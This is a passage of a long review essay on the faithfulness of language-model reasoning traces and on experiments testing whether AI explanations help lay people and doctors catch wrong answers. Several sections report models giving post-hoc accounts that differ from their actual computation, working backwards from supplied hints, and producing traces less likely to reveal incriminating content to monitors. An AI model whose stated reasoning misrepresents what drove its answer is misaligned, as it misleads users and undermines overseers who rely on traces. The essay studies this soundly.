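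Anthropic's best-known example is a model adding 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, the model's description was a post-hoc explanation, borrowed from textbooks, of how people add.

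The method sometimes finds that the displayed reasoning matches the model's computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model as well as in its text. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily calculate, its text sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of inside the model. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it.

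*A global workspace in language models* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a way to find intermediate results that a model doesn't write down. The researchers gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8 without writing "spider", but the researchers found a pattern for "spider" inside the model. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. A short answer with no displayed reasoning can therefore rest on more than one step, and displayed reasoning may leave out some steps.

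Circuit tracing comes closest to observing what produced an answer, but in 2025 it captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A person also needed a few hours to understand the resulting diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words, so users won't get one with the answer to an everyday question, such as one about tablets.

### What trains a model well and what people can follow

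If a trace mainly helps the model, it need not suit a human reader. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* whether the text that helps a model most is also the text that people find clearest. The questions concerned overlapping events, such as which job someone held while living at a given address, and came with the facts needed to answer them. The researchers compared four kinds of text:

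- raw traces from DeepSeek R1
- summaries of those traces, written by another model in under 100 words
- post-hoc explanations of R1's answers, written by the same model
- short verified traces, which a program assembled from the relevant facts

First they used each kind of text, paired with correct answers, to train four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. Training on R1's raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The verified traces were among the least useful, along with traces the researchers had deliberately made wrong. So whether the steps were correct mattered little for training.

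Then 100 people recruited online, 25 for each kind of text, each read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The order was almost the reverse:

| Text | Could follow each step | Helped to understand the conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 traces | 3.46 | lowest of the four | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Post-hoc explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Verified traces | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

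People found the verified traces easiest to follow and the raw ones hardest by a wide margin. Summaries came second on most questions, which supports the companies' choice to show them if the aim is comfortable reading. But these clarity ratings came from small groups and covered one type of puzzle, and they don't show whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. For faithfulness, readers rated whether the reasoning fitted the facts supplied, not whether it matched R1's computation, which they had no way of knowing.

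### The dispute over whether traces explain

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is not an explanation of the answer. They say a faithful explanation must be sound, must have causally affected the answer, and must include all the relevant causes. In hint tests, some traces omit a cause, and in truncation tests, some have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues expect more such failures because a model computes along many paths at once, while a written trace is a single line of argument that can at best describe part of the computation. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used step-by-step reasoning nonetheless treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

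Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also ran the R1 study, objects to calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) prefer "intermediate tokens". They argue that the usual names lead people to assume that the text resembles human steps and reveals how the model works. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that the tokens help models perform but denies that they carry meaning for the end user.

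Defenders of reasoning traces mostly accept that the traces are incomplete. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating step-by-step thought counts as reasoning because it can produce information the model did not have before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, calls for more research into reading traces to catch dangerous behaviour, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. The algebra results of Lanham and colleagues support the defenders. A model has little need to reason in a hint test, because the prompt gives it an answer, but when it can't solve a problem in one go, it has to write something down, and what it writes affects the result.

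Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add a different kind of evidence. They point out that hint tests lose their signal as models improve, because stronger models fall for fewer hints. Their own test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next answer. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and cites the patient's age. An observer who believes the explanation will expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

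score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped the observer more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about the model itself. The results held when reasoning traces replaced the explanations.

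The same experiment found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. A user who saw only the first answer would have found the principle reasonable and could not have known that the model did not apply it. The observers were language models, so the scores don't show how much a person would learn.

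The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still recommend step-by-step reasoning for communication, and hardly anyone claims that a trace is a full record. The disagreement is about how accurately the text a model needs to reach its answer describes its calculation. Truncation tests can't settle this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a case in which the model needs the text as scaffolding for its calculation, although the words don't reflect what it calculates. Rewording the trace can reveal whether a model has hidden information in its exact phrasing. When Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023, performance stayed about the same, so the phrasing was not what helped.

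Models also need a trace for fewer kinds of problems than before. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a written trace is "greatly expanded". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's trace is less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. Anthropic's more powerful models have better internal scores for unfaithful reasoning. But Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and the companies' measures differ too much to compare.

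The argument from hard problems applies only when the problem is hard for the model, and a question that baffles a lay user may be easy for the model. A current model can very likely answer the question about ibuprofen and aspirin without writing out any reasoning first, as the 2023 model could with school science questions. The displayed reasoning is least likely to have produced the answer on easy questions like these, which are probably a large share of what lay users ask.

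### Unfaithful reasons that can still be checked

All these tests compare a model's stated reasons with what caused its answer, not with a standard of good reasoning. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is unfaithful, but the method is valid, and anyone who learned it can use it to confirm that the sum is 95. Barez and colleagues describe a similar argument about medicine, which they attribute to other researchers. In this argument, a model reaches the right diagnosis by matching similar cases and then explains it from textbook knowledge, which lets a doctor verify it. Barez and colleagues worry that such an explanation can also hide a systematic bias, which would show up only over many patients.

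A perfectly faithful account might be useless to a reader. For the same sum, it would be a map of interacting numbers that takes an expert hours to understand. People struggled even with the raw R1 traces, which are far more readable.

The measurements may also be unreliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same thing twice, so a single run is weak evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have checked faithfulness tests against traces that experts had labelled faithful or unfaithful, and on tasks built so that the output shows what the model must have computed. Both checks are tied to particular tasks, so their results may not hold for other questions.

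A faithful explanation helps lay users most when the real cause of an answer is a reason they can recognise as bad. Few people can judge a paragraph on stomach bleeding, but anyone can see the problem with "the user seems to think it is safe, so the answer is yes". In the hint tests, influences of this kind often appeared in the trace but not in the answer.

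## Experiments: do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Most experiments on whether explanations help readers use the same basic design. Researchers have a model answer questions with known answers, and they fix the share of wrong answers in advance, often at half. They recruit people online and randomly choose which answers appear alone and which appear with explanations. Each person judges whether the model is right, or gives their own answer after seeing the model's. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two conditions that is too large to be luck must come from showing the explanations.

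### Measuring overreliance

The main results are the percentage of right answers people accept and the percentage of wrong answers they accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why the overall rate of agreement can't replace these two figures. Suppose a system gets two out of three yes-or-no questions right, and someone accepts two of its three answers. They get all three questions right if they reject the wrong answer, but only one if they reject a right answer.

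Researchers also use several other measures with similar names, and the numbers are not comparable. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends heavily on how many wrong answers the researchers include. Someone who accepts answers at random will have a false trust of 50% if half the answers are wrong, and 5% if one in twenty is. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts overreliance only when people switch from a right answer to wrong advice, which its question-answering teams did 1.7% of the time. In the experiments described below, people accepted between a third and four-fifths of the wrong answers, but many of them had no answer of their own. Lay users often don't have one either, so the share of wrong answers accepted is the more useful figure for them.

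### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than building a set of right and wrong answers. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a trust rating covers the system as a whole, while people accept or reject its advice case by case.

People also rely on AI systems they consider unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials, even after receiving feedback on its answers. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems invented facts and were weak at mathematics, but still relied on them heavily.

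Even when trust and reliance do rise and fall together, more trust isn't necessarily better. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better on questions it had answered correctly and worse on questions it had got wrong. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that showing a chatbot's "thinking" changed how people rated its empathy and trustworthiness. This finding is only about impressions, because the participants were discussing personal problems and had no right or wrong answers to accept or reject.

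### Explanations and sources beside factual answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. Many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, took ChatGPT's explanations to describe how it had reached its answers.

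The main experiment had 308 American adults. Each used a fictional AI system called Theta to help answer eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers generated the paragraphs by asking ChatGPT why the right or the wrong answer was correct.

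| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural than the right one.

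Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. People also became more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer fell from 71% to 28%. This drop is worrying in itself because asking a follow-up question is one of the few checks a lay user can easily make.

Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but they may have been more careful anyway. All the links also led to real, relevant pages, which users of actual products can't count on.

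Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. But even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, people still accepted wrong answers most of the time when the explanation contained information that disproved them.

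Warren, Shklovski and colleagues got a different result in *Show me the evidence* (2026) when they put the evidence on the same screen. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. A model gave a verdict on each claim, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and could open each of the two documents behind the verdict with one click. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39% with a justification of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

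Nearly everyone opened some of the evidence. People who got no explanation were the most likely to open all of it (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations). So the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, without measurable harm. Acceptance rates were low partly because participants, unlike someone using a chatbot at home, could choose "do more research" without having to do any.

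### Longer explanations and admitted doubt

People may take the length of an explanation as a sign of its quality. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level.

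The researchers used the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

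In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

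People gave much lower estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when that probability is low. In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations.

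However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Lay users can learn from an honest warning that an answer is doubtful, but they still need a way to find a better one.

### Five ways of presenting an exam answer

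Palod and colleagues compared the displays that users of reasoning models are most likely to see. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

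There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation with arguments only for the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Another model wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

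share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the trace, the share is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. Another table in the paper gives the share directly, and the two versions differ by up to about one percentage point.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
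| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 54% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 65% | 52% | 51% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 47% | 60.4% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. This partly fits the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and about 4 for wrong ones. It fits the trace poorly, since the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. People with a trace also judged as many answers correctly as people with a two-sided explanation.

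The traces helped people recognise right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. Only the two-sided explanation clearly did both on these figures. It would be the better choice wherever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, such as when someone asks about mixing medicines.

After each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and only 36% of those whose traces they found unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. Most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong. Perhaps R1's traces were harder to follow when the model had difficulty with a question, and readers took their confusion as a warning. Most companies now show summaries instead of traces, which could remove that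 warning.

People called 83% of one-sided explanations helpful, compared with 72% of two-sided explanations, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. But one-sided explanations also led people to accept the most wrong answers, so a company that chose its display by these ratings would have picked the worst one for catching errors.

The results also varied with how well people knew the problem. Among those who said they didn't know how to solve it, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, 59% with a trace, 57% with either a summary or a two-sided explanation, and 51% with a one-sided explanation. These people were the closest to lay users, although they had studied science at school. A later section compares lay and expert readers directly.

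All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, for a total of only 100 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 44% to 64% with the answer alone and from 37% to 57% with the two-sided explanation. By a rough calculation, the true effect of a trace on this share could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise.

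Palod and colleagues ran 12 statistical tests on people's judgements, each comparing the two-sided explanation with another display. Two reached the usual threshold for significance. With the two-sided explanation, people judged more answers correctly than with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). With 12 tests, one such result could easily occur by chance, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. No test compared the trace with the answer alone, although the claim about traces depends on that comparison. A study would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a real fall from 54% to 47%.

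The two-sided explanation is worth testing in that larger study. It is easy to produce, and it gives lay users some of the debate between experts that a single chatbot answer lacks. But the arguments against an answer could be better. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve the result. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether R1 made that mistake.

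### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning, whereas the experiments described so far asked people to judge answers. Each of 800 online workers saw one case: a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the step-by-step reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

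| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions, even though they were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Omissions were also the most common fault in reasoning that six models produced without interference, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of it. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because people also leave out steps they consider obvious.

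A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They did so in 40.5% of cases when the text used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% when it used words such as "might". Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82. Park and colleagues conclude that agreement is the main influence on trust, and that people who like the verdict don't look hard at the reasoning. This is plausible for moral questions, on which most people already have a view. But the researchers did not control whether a participant agreed, so the influence could run the other way. Participants answered the question about errors first, and someone who spots a contradiction has good reason to reject the verdict and trust the system less. When the reasoning was flawed, participants who had reported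 an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who hadn't rated it at 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning.

The study also can't show whether the reasoning helped people reach right answers, because only a dataset's labels determined which moral verdicts counted as right. Nobody in the study had to act on a verdict.

### Fluent accounts of another model's prediction

Companies also use language models to explain the output of other software, such as a forecast or a credit score. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on a program that predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. A standard method calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, had contributed to the prediction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 then turned the numbers into a short narrative. Such narratives had scored highly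 for plausibility and clarity in earlier tests.

The readers in this study were the same two language models, standing in for people without expertise. They made 2,730 judgements across five experiments, such as estimating how far off a prediction was. The narratives did not measurably improve accuracy in any experiment. In one, the readers were right 45% of the time without a narrative, 48% with the correct one and 46% with one about a different week. Their average confidence in the same three conditions was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the increases are tiny, and the one for the narrative about a different week fell just short of statistical significance.

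The result was much clearer in the last experiment, where the researchers corrupted the inputs to make the predictions unreliable, for example by making recent consumption in winter weeks look far too low. Readers identified 30% of the bad predictions without a narrative and 15% with one. The narrative faithfully described the corrupted numbers but made them sound reasonable, which hid the failure.

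In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, approved 57.8% of the answers to a set of questions, although only 23.2% of the answers were correct. It approved even more after seeing the reasoning. We don't know how far this result applies to people. It matters more directly for systems in which one model checks another's work.

### The effect of an artificial error rate

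In their separate experiments, Kim, Warren, Palod and their colleagues made half of the answers wrong. With an even split, people can't score well by accepting everything, and researchers learn the most about wrong answers from a limited number of participants. But current models are right far more than half the time on most everyday questions, and a different error rate can change which display works best.

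The acceptance rates of Kim and colleagues can illustrate this. Suppose they stayed the same while Theta's accuracy rose from 50% to 95%:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct final answers if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct final answers if Theta is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 53% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 52% | 77% |

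When half of the answers are wrong, people do best with sources alone. When more than about 75% are right, people reach more correct final answers with explanations alone than with sources alone, but only because explanations lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people would accept 41 of those 50 with explanations and 34 with sources. Whether avoiding seven errors is worth rejecting more right answers depends on how much harm the errors do.

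But the acceptance rates would probably change. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw only eight answers and never learned whether they were right. Someone who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot will presumably check the next one less carefully, so these experiments may underestimate overreliance in daily life. The mistakes that remain in a very accurate model are also likely to be subtler than Theta's wrong explanations, which ChatGPT wrote on request. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model's suggestions raised people's accuracy on the 46 questions it had got right but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had got wrong.

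Most of the experiments also gave people a single fixed reply and asked them not to look anything up. This isolates the effect of the display, but a real user can ask again, search the web or ring a pharmacist. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In that study, 77 people worked on three tasks with a chatbot whose replies contained planted, plausible misinformation, and the researchers measured how much of it ended up in the finished work. This design shows whether people check without being told to, but researchers lose some control over what each person reads.

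## Experiments comparing lay users with experts

Goldman expected novices to have trouble with an expert's reasons because only people in the field can assess many of those reasons. If he is right, the same explanation should help an expert catch errors but do little for a lay user. Most of the experiments described so far can't test this because they recruited only people with limited knowledge of the subject. Several medical studies have shown explanations to doctors, and one showed them to both doctors and the public.

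### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

*Nature Medicine* published the largest comparison on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, an earlier version of the paper, describe its two main experiments. (This is Orson Xu, not the Xu who measured AI Overviews.)

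In the first experiment, 623 members of the public learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI system was right about ten of them. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI system was right about 79% of the time.

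The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI system's prediction and its confidence level
- a heat map of the photograph
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a short written explanation

The written explanations were post-hoc. A separate image model made every prediction, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, to justify each one, including those that were wrong.

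Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% of the time with the AI system. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

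Written explanations helped people most when the AI system was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. They produced the highest overall accuracy because the system was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, written explanations would lead to higher accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the system was right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, and most of the benefit of AI help came from people correctly recognising harmless moles. The evidence on wrong predictions is also limited, because each person saw only two of them, and the extra harm from written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.035).

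One case shows why the errors were hard to catch. The AI system classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and one reason GPT-4V gave was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. GPT-4V rarely invented a feature, but it more often cited one that was only partly present or hard to see, and lay people couldn't tell how much weight such a feature deserved.

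Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, even poor written explanations raised lay users' accuracy about 12 points more than poor heat maps did. Zewe reports in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

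Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the headline result suggests. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers that wrong advice could change. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI system's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. Lay people had only two options and started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

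To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). But this measure partly reflects how much people know, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and proposed a different wrong one would also count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate without help (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others).

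Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the prediction alone raised doctors' accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for written explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that doctors did worse with explanations than with the prediction alone. Xu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better.

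Written explanations helped the doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI help. This matters because a doctor who knows they are unsure can refer the patient to a specialist. For lay people, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

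A radiology experiment published in April 2026 seems to show that doctors benefit from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case included a short description of the patient and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a note on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

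| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Of the differences from working without AI, only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasons also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040).

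But the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons also got more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it gave those reasons and 15 when it gave only the answer. Each case counts for five percentage points, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time. By a rough calculation, the extra correct answer could account for two to four of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences. The advantage of step-by-step reasons over the plain answer remained significant when they controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016), but not when they controlled instead for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (p = 0.081). The advantage shrank to 2.5 points when they controlled for decision time and the length of the texts.

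The researchers also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists were right about 94% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 90% with the plain answer and 96% with the list. Step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference.

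They conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. The last column of the table doesn't support this, since radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasons as with the plain answer. Only the list of five was clearly worse than the plain answer. The researchers suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. In the example they print, the notes on the lower-ranked diagnoses mostly explain why each is less likely, which strengthens the case for the first. By contrast, the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested included arguments against the proposed answer.

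On these cases, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better on average by accepting all of its answers, whether or not it gave reasons.

### Why the studies of doctors disagree

The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a real benefit of two or three points would fit the results of both. In the skin study, the estimated effect of a written explanation on doctors, compared with a prediction alone, ranged from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. In the radiology study, the estimated advantage of step-by-step reasons over a plain answer ranged from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

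In the skin study, the same image model supplied the predictions for every display, so the AI was equally accurate in each, whereas in the radiology study the format changed GPT-4's answers as well as its explanations. The skin study's simplest display gave a bare prediction, but the "plain" answer in the radiology study averaged 63 words and could include a brief rationale, so the researchers were partly comparing a short explanation with a long one.

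The doctors' knowledge is another likely cause. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and were reading scans, which is their job. The primary care physicians were working on skin conditions they usually couldn't identify from a photograph. A doctor outside their specialty may be closer to a lay user than to an expert, at least on a hard case.

A third study only partly supports this idea. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists judged possible melanomas, first with an AI system's predictions alone and then with explanations as well. Their average accuracy rose slightly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The researchers found no correlation between experience and improvement, although more experienced dermatologists should have gained more if knowledge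 makes explanations useful. Perhaps all the dermatologists already knew enough to check the explanations.

### The public with a medical chatbot

In the skin study, the AI system received the photograph directly. Someone who consults a chatbot about symptoms must describe them, and may leave out something important. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole exchange between user and chatbot with 1,298 adults in the UK.

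Each participant worked on up to two of ten scenarios that doctors had written about common conditions. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

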